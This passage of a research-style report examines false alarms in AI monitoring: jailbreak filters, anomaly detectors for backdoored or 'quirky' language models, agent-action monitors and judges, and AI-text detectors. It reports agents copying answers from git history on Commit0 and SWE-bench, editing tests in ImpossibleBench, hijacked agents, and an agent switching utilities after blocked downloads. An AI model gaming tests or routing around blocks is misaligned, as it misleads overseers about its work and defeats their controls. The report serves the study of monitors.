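The 99% in the last row depends on the test's mix of prompts, so it doesn't predict how the filter would perform in a real service. In each condition, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold with the best F1, a score that averages precision and the detection rate and ignores harmless prompts that pass. Almost half the prompts were attacks, so flagging everything gives a fairly high F1 of about 0.65. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.002, and nobody would choose that threshold. The filter still ranked attacks above harmless prompts somewhat more often than chance, with an AUC of 0.67, but the row does show that no threshold worked well once harmless prompts became this surprising. Because the researchers reset the threshold for each condition, the test doesn't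 show how a fixed one would perform as users' prompts change.

Their own detector did better, but it still flagged 18% of harmless prompts at best. They suggest using it to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a slower safety classifier. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to LLaMA Guard. More than nine in ten of the prompts that the entropy detector sent on were harmless, so it would have worked poorly by itself. But adding it as a first stage reduced the share of attacks caught only from 85% to 82%. The precision and detection rates in the paper imply that it also reduced the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, from about 1.1% with LLaMA Guard alone to about 0.8%.

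### Users of less common languages

A perplexity filter could raise more false alarms for people who write in a less common language, because perplexity depends on whose writing the model learned from. These studies did not measure how many more. Alshaalan and Rodrigues reported a single false-positive rate for their multilingual questions and the other harmless prompts combined. They left Swahili and Finnish out of the test with doubled and tripled perplexities because of "extreme tokenization artifacts". A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may break a word of a less common language into many fragments. The first fragment can be hard to predict and the rest easy, which makes the average per token difficult to compare with the average for English.

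Leaving out such languages makes sense in a comparison of detectors, but it excludes some of the users most likely to have trouble. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend auditing false-positive rates across languages and domains. The Gemini team translated attacks into German, Spanish, French and Chinese and measured how often they succeeded. A test of false alarms would instead need harmless messages in each language, scored against the same threshold.

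### From unusual inputs to unusual reasons

A rare prompt may need only familiar processing. Perhaps nobody has ever asked a model to add two particular seven-digit numbers, but the model can add them the way it adds any others. A monitor that checks the processing could let such a prompt through.

Mechanistic anomaly detection began with *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. The post's example is a model that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same either way, so nobody can tell the two cases apart by checking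 the output. The post proposes finding the reason for the model's predictions in normal cases and testing whether that reason also accounts for a new prediction.

*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on this line of research, describes the test. Researchers first try to explain why the model performs well on reference data, using certain features of its activations (the numbers its internal layers compute). They then try to predict the model's performance on a new input from those features alone. If the features are sufficient, the model is behaving normally; otherwise, the monitor flags the input.

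Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* reduces the problem, for experiments, to a model, a set of trusted inputs and a set of untrusted inputs. Jenner assumes that the model's behaviour on the trusted inputs is normal. The detector must then classify each untrusted input as normal or anomalous without any labelled examples of anomalies. Jenner acknowledges that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

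Most detectors that researchers have built rely on statistics instead of explanations. They record the model's activations on the trusted set, then calculate the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary together. A common anomaly score for a new case with activations x is its Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With one feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also accounts for which features normally rise and fall together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A case 2 above average on both has a distance of about 2.1, but a case 2 above average on one and 2 below on the other has a distance of about 8.9, because that combination almost never occurs in the trusted set.

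The formula is ordinary outlier detection applied to activations. It does not account for why an activation is unusual, so a small or varied group of harmless tasks can get high scores here too.

### The "quirky" models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a test in which researchers know when the model's reasoning is abnormal. They trained language models to answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detector's trusted set contains only Alice's easy questions, because people may be able to vouch for a model's answers only when the questions are easy. The detector must then distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Alice's hard questions are a natural source of false alarms because they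 are harmless but fall outside the trusted set.

A detector could pass this test by reacting to the name, as EleutherAI's *mad research update* points out. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore gave each character 16 names in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test used the other twelve names for each character and questions from the hardest quarter. In a comparison using one detector and one model, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock). Some of the earlier success had apparently come from unusual names in the input rather than unusual reasoning.

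Johnston and colleagues trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many kinds of detector. Some detectors used the activations directly, while others used attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the model affected the final answer. The researchers scored these features with the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and other methods. The table gives the AUC for each task, averaged over the detectors, followed by the best result.

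| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
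| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection was good on arithmetic, uneven on Mistral's other tasks, and often close to guessing on Llama's. Llama's results were poor partly because it had not learned to answer differently for the two characters on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was no difference to detect. But it had learned to do so for city populations and sentiment, and detection was still poor. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better tests. The "best" columns also overstate how well an operator would do, because the operator would have to pick a detector before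 knowing which one would do best.

Trying a different detector often did not help. Detectors that scored the activations in different ways tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their results. Attribution-based detectors were less similar to these, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, which reports earlier results from the same project, found that the attribution methods, though more mechanistic, did not consistently beat those that used only activations.

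The study's main limitation for assessing false alarms is that it reports only AUC. A detector can rank cases perfectly and still flag every harmless one, as in the earlier example of a group whose scores all rise by the same amount. Suppose Alice's easy questions score about 10, her hard questions about 20, and Bob's hard questions about 30. The test compares only the hard questions, and the AUC is 1 because all of Bob's score higher than all of Alice's. But an operator who has only Alice's easy questions might set the threshold at 13, and the monitor would then flag all of her hard questions. A perfect score for addition in the table does not rule this out.

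The science questions contained an even bigger harmless change. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set, and over 99% were "false" in the hard set. Johnston and colleagues had not intended this, but kept the task to see how the change would affect the detectors. An operator could face the same problem if, for example, the model had granted most of the requests in the trusted set and a new group of users made requests that it rightly refused.

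### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a different signal. Instead of comparing activations, they make small random changes to the model's parameters and see which cases the changes affect in the same way. The method has four steps:

1. Choose trusted examples that the model processes normally.
2. Generate a thousand or more slightly altered versions of the model, all close to the original.
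3. For each version, calculate the loss on every trusted example and on the new case. The loss is a measure of how improbable an answer is to that version. For the new case, it refers to the original model's own answer, so nobody needs to know the correct one.
4. Correlate the new case's losses with those of each trusted example, and average the correlations.

If the new case depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, their losses should rise and fall together. A low average correlation between the losses counts as an anomaly.

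Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trainer builds into a model to appear when the input contains a trigger. One language model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer, even if the biography and the request looked ordinary. The new method had an AUC of 0.982 on this backdoor, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance of the activations. Its AUC was at least 0.98 on every language-model backdoor in the comparison, including one whose trainers had disguised the activations. This is good evidence that the method can detect unusual processing of ordinary-looking inputs.

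It also had an AUC of 1.0 on the quirky addition task, with only Alice's examples in the trusted set. This is weaker evidence because the test questions were no harder than the training ones, each character had only one name, and some of the older detectors had already reached 1.0 on addition.

The method also flags kinds of input that are missing from the reference set. Keenan and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a model that sorts images into ten classes of animals and vehicles, and the house numbers formed their own clusters, far from the other images. On a standard benchmark for that image model, two versions of the method had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.87 for inputs fairly similar to the training images, and 0.94 and 0.90 for very different ones. A plain-language summary of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* lists this ability among the method's strengths.

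This is a strength for the image model. A house number belongs to none of the ten classes, so any answer is wrong, and with a flag the operator knows not to rely on it. A general-purpose language model, however, may correctly answer a question about Finnish grammar or an obscure programming language even if the trusted set contains nothing similar. If the monitor is meant to find misbehaviour, a flag on that answer is a false alarm. The flag might still be reasonable if it only prompted the model to double-check its work, but not if it led to a refusal or counted against the user.

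### Small groups in the trusted set

Adding the new task to the trusted set is an obvious remedy, but averaging the correlations can undo much of the benefit. Suppose the trusted set consists of 95% common tasks and 5% rare ones. Two cases of the same kind have a correlation of 0.8, and two cases of different kinds have a correlation of 0.1. The average correlations with the trusted set are then:

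- common task: 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765
- rare task: 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135
- real anomaly, unlike anything in the set: 0.1

The rare task scores almost the same as the anomaly, although the trusted set contains examples of the rare task. The small-group penalty also appears in this detector, which does not estimate densities.

An experiment by Keenan and colleagues suggests the same. To test the effect of mistakes in the trusted set, they contaminated it with images that contained the backdoor trigger. When these images made up 5% of the set, the AUC of the averaging method fell only from 0.984 to 0.931. This is reassuring for an operator who worries that some attacks have slipped into the trusted set, because most attacks still stand out. But a harmless task that makes up 5% of the trusted set might stand out nearly as much.

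Another version of the method for image models averages the correlations within each class of image and keeps the highest average. In the example above, doing the same across kinds of task would give common and rare tasks the same score of 0.8. Somebody would first have to sort the trusted examples into suitable kinds, which is harder for conversations than for pictures of aeroplanes and cats. Accommodating rare harmless behaviour in this way also makes it easier for rare harmful behaviour to pass as normal. The version for images was more sensitive to contamination, with its AUC falling from 0.997 to 0.878.

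The size of the trusted set matters less for catching backdoors than for covering harmless uses. On one image model, the version that uses classes reached an AUC of 0.988 with 50 trusted examples. The language-model tests used 313. A few hundred examples may define normal behaviour well enough when an experiment's harmless prompts are all similar, but they cannot represent everything people ask a general-purpose assistant to do.

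### What a harmless new task does to the argument

Monitoring a model's reasons instead of its inputs could reduce both kinds of error. The monitor could let through a rare prompt that the model handles in the usual way and still flag an ordinary-looking prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour. The backdoor results support the claim about hidden behaviour, but there is much weaker evidence for the claim about harmless rare prompts, because these studies mostly measured how well detectors rank anomalies above normal cases, not how often harmless but unusual cases set off an alarm.

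Keenan and colleagues' explanation of why their method works also gives a reason to expect such alarms. They argue that a backdoor must rely mostly on parameters that can change without much effect on the trusted answers, because otherwise it would damage those answers and ordinary testing would reveal it. A harmless skill that the trusted set never uses would presumably rely on such parameters too. For example, if the set contains no Finnish, the parameters that matter only for Finnish can change without affecting any trusted answer. The detector could therefore fail to distinguish a new skill from a hidden backdoor.

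How often a detector flags harmless tasks depends on how finely it distinguishes between mechanisms. Adding longer numbers than before might count as the same mechanism or a new one, and without an agreed definition nobody can say which is correct. A detector that makes coarser distinctions would let through more harmless tasks, but also more misbehaviour.

A model's reason for an answer can be unusual without being bad. In the quirky experiments, the detectors picked out Bob about as well when the characters happened to give the same answer as when they disagreed. On Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUC of 0.84 when they agreed and 0.81 when they disagreed. The method should work this way, since a faulty rule that happens to give the right answer once may fail later. But a model can also use an unfamiliar rule because it has found a better way to solve a problem, or because the problem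 requires one. Telling these cases apart requires judging the rule itself.

Sometimes it may be impractical even to tell two reasons apart. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the Fermat test for prime numbers as its best example of mechanisms that may be hard to distinguish. The test picks a random number a smaller than n, and passes n if aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do the Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which are not prime. A number can therefore pass for either of two reasons. A monitor that could not tell them apart would have to flag both or neither, much like the behavioural rule applied to an unauthorised agent and its harmless twin.

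The usual way of choosing a threshold does not solve the problem of new tasks. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to flag a chosen share of the trusted set, such as 5%, or adjusting it to the scores of recent traffic. If anomalies are rare, nearly every flag at a 5% rate is a false alarm, and that rate holds only for harmless cases that resemble the trusted set. Adjusting to recent traffic could stop the alarms for a new task as it became common, but the first people to try the task would still be flagged. The detector could also stop flagging misbehaviour that became common.

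A second monitor may not help either. Functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per case on a small language model, compared with a tenth of a second for methods that use activations, so Keenan and colleagues envisage a faster monitor that passes suspicious cases to functional attribution for confirmation. This would remove false alarms that only the first monitor raises, but a harmless task missing from both monitors' trusted sets could set off both.

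A better test would deliberately include a harmless change and count the false alarms. *USAD* (2026) does this for a detector of tampered images, which compares batches of images with a clean reference set. The researchers tested it on batches from a newer collection of the same kinds of image and on batches that an attacker had altered slightly. Two versions of the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the harmless new batches and caught all the altered ones. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of the harmless new batches, they still caught more than 99.5% of the altered ones. In this case, an operator who had samples of the harmless change in advance could allow for it and miss almost none of the altered batches.

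The quirky models would allow the same test for language. An experimenter could set the threshold on Alice's easy questions and count how many of her hard questions score above it. This would give a false-positive rate for harmless but unfamiliar questions, which the AUC does not provide.

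## Monitors of what AI agents do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files or send emails. Any operator who keeps a log can monitor what an agent does, whereas detectors that read a model's internals need access to its computation. Harmless actions can look suspicious in a log because agents work differently from people and from one another.

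### Comparing groups of agents

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool for finding kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. An ordinary outlier detector looks for actions that are rare overall, while Hodoscope looks for actions that one group of agents performs more often than the others. The groups may be different models taking the same test, or one model working under different conditions. The method has five steps:

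1. Split each agent's transcript into actions, one for each use of a tool.
2. Have a language model summarise each action in two short lines: what the agent did, and its probable reason. The summary leaves out the names of files and projects, so two agents that search for a function in different projects get nearly the same summary.
3. Convert each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar numbers for similar summaries.
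4. Place the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together. Smaller groups count extra at this step, so that the largest group doesn't determine the layout.
5. Estimate how densely each group's actions cover every part of the map, and compare the groups.

The comparison at a point p uses the density difference:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (sum of the other groups' densities at p) ÷ (K − 1)

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g's actions at p, and K is the number of groups. If one of four groups has a density of 0.09 at p and the others have 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the difference is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. The map colours such areas red, and a reviewer can click on a point to read the action.

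A reviewer who prefers a list can have the program rank a group's actions. It starts with the most distinctive action and then repeatedly picks the one with the highest score:

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already picked

The weight rises with the density difference. Multiplying by distance keeps the list from filling up with near-copies of the first action.

Each density describes a single group, so a group's size doesn't add to its score as it does in an ordinary outlier detector. However, the estimates for a small group are noisier.

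### Copied answers in Commit0 and SWE-bench

Commit0 is a programming test that removes most of the code from a software project and asks an agent to write it again. Its designers left the project's history in place, so an agent could look up the original code with "git log", a standard command that lists past changes. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on the test and saw a cluster of such actions distinctive to one of them, MiniMax-M2.5. When they read examples, they found the agent was copying the answers.

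They told the test's maintainers, who removed the history and ran the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as one would expect if it now had to write the code itself. Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests there were only 16 tasks. If so, these four models lost two tasks each, and some of those losses could be due to chance.

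The tool also found two problems that others had already reported. The agent iQuest-Coder had looked up future fixes in the history of projects in SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults. Only 79 of its 4,006 actions involved "git log", but they formed a cluster that a reviewer could spot within minutes. In ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that nobody can solve honestly, the map showed several ways of cheating, such as editing the tests or adding code for special cases.

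Zhong and colleagues measured the saving in effort by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. They compared Hodoscope's ranking with a random order and averaged over ten runs.

| Test | Misbehaving share of actions | First found, Hodoscope | First found, random order | Confirmed in first 20, Hodoscope | Confirmed in first 20, random order |
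|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1st | 6th | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4th | 91st | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3rd | 29th | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The effort fell by a factor of 6 to 23. The share for SWE-bench is higher than 79 in 4,006 because the scoring rule also counted a related command.

### Why people give the verdict

Hodoscope ranks candidates for review but doesn't classify any as misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues chose this design because a distinctive habit may be a legitimate strategy, such as a different way of finding bugs. For example, programmers use "git log" every day to see why somebody changed a line of code. Using it was cheating here only because the history contained the answers.

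The formula produces candidates even when a group of agents has done nothing wrong. Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so its difference from the average density of the other groups adds up to zero. Unless the two densities match everywhere, the difference must be positive in some areas. The map shows those areas in red, and somebody has to look at them.

The main published measure, the time to the first real problem, does not show how many harmless clusters a reviewer must dismiss. The closest thing to a precision figure comes from the counts for the first 20 actions, which imply that 28% of the top-ranked actions in Commit0 were confirmed misbehaviour, and about 6% in the other two tests. These figures are probably too low, because the scoring rules counted only the clearest cases and the ranking is designed to move on to other behaviour after finding one example. But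 cheating was widespread in all three tests, so a company reviewing agents that mostly behave well would find fewer real problems among its candidates, and it would never know when to stop looking.

Zhong and colleagues also tried a more conventional outlier method, which ranked an action higher the less it resembled the other groups' actions. On SWE-bench, it took 87 actions to reach the first real problem, three times as many as a random order. They explain that this method cannot distinguish a one-off oddity from a habit shared by many of a group's actions. Hodoscope looks for shared habits, so it should produce fewer false leads from one-off oddities, but it may miss misbehaviour that occurs in only one transcript. It is also less useful when every group misbehaves equally often.

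Leaving the verdict to people works only if they keep paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a programming agent's actions one at a time. The researchers replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative, and the testers were not working on their own projects, but such a decline is to be expected when nearly every request is harmless.

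### Language models as judges

A language model can replace the human reviewer, but it may not recognise a kind of misbehaviour it hasn't been told about. Zhong and colleagues showed one of the "git log" actions to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which described it as "a routine investigation step". After they explained how other agents had used the command to cheat, the model flagged the action. This was a single case, and in most settings the first answer would have been right.

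*AutoMonitor-Bench* tests such judges on 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one misbehaves. The pairs cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

- safety and permission violations, such as giving harmful advice or writing insecure code
- sycophancy and bias, where a model drops a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one
- specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem

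The researchers tested 22 models as judges. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The table gives the false-positive rate and then the miss rate for four models when made to answer only yes or no.

| Judge | Safety violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% / 49% | 25% / 29% | 50% / 18% | 32% / 36% |
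| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% / 1% | 21% / 33% | 65% / 10% | 41% / 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% / 6% | 18% / 24% | 55% / 21% | 36% / 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% / 14% | 14% / 49% | 47% / 38% | 39% / 30% |

Three of the four judges raised more false alarms on specification gaming than on any other category. The requests in that category contained bait, such as a promised bonus or a note that nobody would check the result, and harmless responses ignored it. The judges may have flagged honest responses because of the bait in the requests.

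Three of the four judges raised more false alarms when prompted to quote evidence for their verdicts, even though they were also instructed to be conservative and not to speculate. The overall false-positive rate rose from 32% to 50% for GPT-4o-mini, from 41% to 53% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 36% to 58% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell slightly for Qwen3-14B. The researchers suggest that judges read too much into whatever they can easily quote. All four missed less misbehaviour with this prompt.

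Extra training reduced some errors but increased others. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero, with a false-positive rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. When they trained it on sycophancy instead, it missed little on almost any task, but its false-positive rates were between 64% and 93%. Adding examples to the prompt can also make a monitor worse. When Zhong and colleagues gave judges six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope, two older models got somewhat better at ranking cheats above honest work. But GPT-5.4-mini, one of the strongest judges they tried, went from catching 86% of cheating to 58% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

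The false-positive rates in *AutoMonitor-Bench* are much higher than an operator should expect in everyday use. The paper matches each case of misbehaviour, many of them deliberately provoked, with a harmless response to the same request, which makes the harmless cases unusually hard to classify. It also concentrates on cheap models, which newer ones have since overtaken. Anthropic's two-stage judge, as mentioned earlier, had a 0.4% false-positive rate on real actions by agents that the company's employees used.

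How much of the transcript a judge sees also matters. Anthropic's judge sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. A version that saw only the actions missed the least misbehaviour, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Deleting a folder, for example, may be reckless or exactly what the user wanted, and the judge can't tell which from the action alone. By default, the judge also trusts only the project that the user is working in, so it may mistake routine uploads to a team's own servers and storage for leaks until the team lists them as trusted.

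Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a blocked action, and calls this evidence that the monitor is "doing real work". But the figure does not show how many blocks were correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Rare attacks

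Half the cases in *AutoMonitor-Bench* are misbehaviour. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None varied that share to measure the effect of rarer attacks.

They then tested their own detectors on agents that an attacker may have hijacked by planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. One detector used the names of the agent's tools and simple features of its behaviour, such as how many different tools it used and how long the results were. It had an AUC of 0.88, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

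Precision also depended on the kind of harmless work in the test. Some of the harmless sessions were "hard negatives", meaning they were difficult to distinguish from harmful ones. Changing only their share of the harmless sessions moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%, or from about 25 false alarms per real one to about eight. Two companies with the same monitor, threshold and number of attacks could therefore get very different numbers of false alarms if one company's ordinary work looks more like an attack.

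Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a publicly available prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With an open model, it usually ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones (AUC 0.93). But at the same attack rate, only 9.6% of the alarms raised by its standard rule would have been for hijacked sessions.

### Coding agents that set off rules for intruders

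*When AI agents look like attackers*, published by the security software company Sophos, gives examples of such ordinary work. Sophos' software uses rules to detect behaviour typical of intruders on customers' computers, and blocks some of it. Over seven days in June 2026, Sophos collected cases on Windows computers in which a coding agent, or a program the agent had started, set off one of these rules.

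Rules against attempts to access saved passwords and logins (credential access) accounted for 56.2% of the blocking hits, counted by unique machine. Rules about suspicious ways of running programs accounted for another 28.8%. Neither figure is a false-positive rate, and Sophos doesn't report how many computers ran agents without triggering a rule or how many of the flagged actions were harmless.

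The credential rule that triggered most often blocks programs that decrypt the logins stored in a web browser. In one case, a popular add-on that lets coding agents operate a browser triggered the rule because it decrypted the saved data to do so. Sophos considered this almost certainly benign but thought blocking it was right, since password thieves do the same thing.

In another case, an agent tried to download the Python programming language from its official website. It used a built-in Windows utility that attackers often use to fetch malicious software, and Sophos blocked the attempt. The agent tried several variations over about ten minutes and then switched to a second utility, which Sophos also blocked. Changing tactics after a failure used to be a good sign of a human intruder, because a simple malicious script would stop, but coding agents now do it routinely.

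Some alarms had more to do with a command's style or a program's rarity than with what the agent was doing. One rule, more than five years old, flags commands written in a roundabout way that intruders have used to disguise them. Agents happen to format some of their commands similarly, and Sophos has since narrowed the rule. Other blocks involved programs with a low reputation score in Sophos's worldwide data. None of those Sophos examined appeared malicious. A newly built program would probably have a low score too, because nobody but its programmer has run it.

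Sophos does not regard all of these alarms as mistakes, because it considers some actions risky whoever performs them, such as reading stored passwords or setting a program to start whenever the computer does. In one session, somebody started an agent with its permission checks turned off, and the agent closed the user's browser and ran a script that read the browser's saved data. Many employers would want to know about this even if there was no intruder.

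How often these monitors are wrong therefore depends on what counts as misbehaviour. Sophos doesn't say what share of its alerts were correct, but The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports a security company's review of about 73,000 alerts triggered by AI tools. Reviewers classed 94.1% as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks, such as an agent running without its safeguards, and 0.02% as real attacks. About one alert in 5,000 was correct if only attacks count, and about one in 17 if risks count too. Both companies sell products for dealing with such alerts, and Sophos describes its seven days of data as a first look.

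### How a new kind of worker makes a baseline wrong

Sophos wrote its older rules on the assumption that ordinary employees almost never use a script to decrypt their browser's passwords. This was reasonable for human office workers, but coding agents do the same jobs by different means. The assumption therefore became wrong even though neither the rules nor intruders' behaviour had changed.

Coding agents can quickly make a good detection rule much less precise, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company has 100,000 computers, and intruders get into ten of them in a week. A rule catches eight of the intrusions and flags two harmless computers, so its precision is 80%. The company then installs coding agents on 5,000 computers, and the rule wrongly flags 2% of these in a week. It now raises 102 false alarms and the same eight real ones, so its precision falls to about 7%. Nearly all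 the false alarms affect people who use agents.

According to The Hacker News, AI tools triggered only 0.43% of the 16.9 million alerts that the company reviewed, but the monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI agents are the top priority in companies' spending plans for behavioural security, although many teams struggle to establish what normal agent activity looks like.

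Exempting known agents from the rules they keep setting off would reduce false alarms, but it could also let attacks through. Checking a program's identity can distinguish a malicious agent from a harmless one that acts the same way, but it does not help when a legitimate agent is following an attacker's instructions. The Hacker News (2026), reporting on the Sophos data, notes that the same actions now come from benign agents, agents run by attackers and agents that attackers have hijacked. It also describes researchers who tricked a coding agent into running an attacker's code within the user's trusted session, which an exemption for that agent would have allowed.

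Operators can instead give each agent its own baseline. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends this because a single threshold for different kinds of agent leads to either false alarms or missed detections. It suggests tracking measures such as outgoing emails for a customer-support agent and the number of commands for a coding agent. This should reduce false alarms for an agent whose work is unusual but consistent. It helps less when an agent receives a new assignment, since even legitimate work may differ greatly from what the agent did before.

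False alarms are also more disruptive under this guidance than with Anthropic's monitor, where one usually leads to a single retry. AWS advises operators to revoke an agent's credentials automatically, within minutes, when an anomaly is severe enough, and to require more than one person to approve restoring the agent. A false alarm could therefore stop a legitimate job until at least two people have reviewed it.

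An agent's baseline can also become outdated overnight if the company that supplies the underlying model replaces it with a new version. *Recursive Governance* (2026) considers a monitor that compares an agent's written reasoning with an approved pattern. A new model may reason differently while doing the same work, so the monitor may raise false alarms or give false reassurance. The paper proposes suspending the agent, discarding the old baseline and building a new one before the agent returns to work. This remedy is untested and would interrupt the agent's work at every update.

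New tools cause similar trouble. Abbasi and colleagues found that when fewer than about half of an agent's tool calls used tools from the detectors' training data, the detectors that had done best on familiar tools did worse than the others, and thresholds set on the training data stopped working properly. This was partly because a detector represented every unfamiliar tool by an input it had never learned to interpret, so its response was essentially arbitrary. Hiding some of the tool names during training largely fixed the ranking problem, because it trained the detectors to handle unknown tools.

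Differences between datasets were harder to overcome. Detectors trained on one collection of agent sessions did no better than chance on another, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them had reached 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested it on sessions from the second collection. This is partly because the detectors could use superficial clues, such as fixed phrases in the attacks, that were specific to one collection. Excellent published results may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a company's own agents.

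Continuously updating the baseline would let it keep up with new models and tools. However, *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that statistical baselines can lose sensitivity when unusual behaviour persists, and that many automated programs are quiet and steady by design. An agent that has copied customer records every night since it was deployed would look normal against its own baseline, and the monitor might raise an alarm only when the copying stopped.

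## AI-text detectors and the writers they accuse

Coding agents set off rules meant to catch intruders because they do ordinary work in an unusual way. Similarly, AI-text detectors wrongly flag people whose ordinary writing has features the detector treats as signs of machine text. The best-known evidence dates from 2023, and detectors have improved greatly since then. Who gets wrongly flagged now depends on the detector, the language and the kind of text.

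### Seven detectors and 91 exam essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven widely used detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of the American ones. The press reported the result, including Times Higher Education in *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023).

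At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 exam essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. If the detectors' errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most. Detectors tend to be wrong about the same essays, so running a suspicious essay through a second detector gives a teacher less confirmation than it seems to.

Those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, so the researchers suspected that limited vocabulary was the cause. To test this, they had ChatGPT rewrite the exam essays with word choices more like a native speaker's, and the share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. ChatGPT had by then rewritten both sets, so flagging either was arguably correct, yet the detectors flagged fewer of the exam essays than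 before. They were evidently responding more to how predictable the words were than to whether a machine had chosen them.

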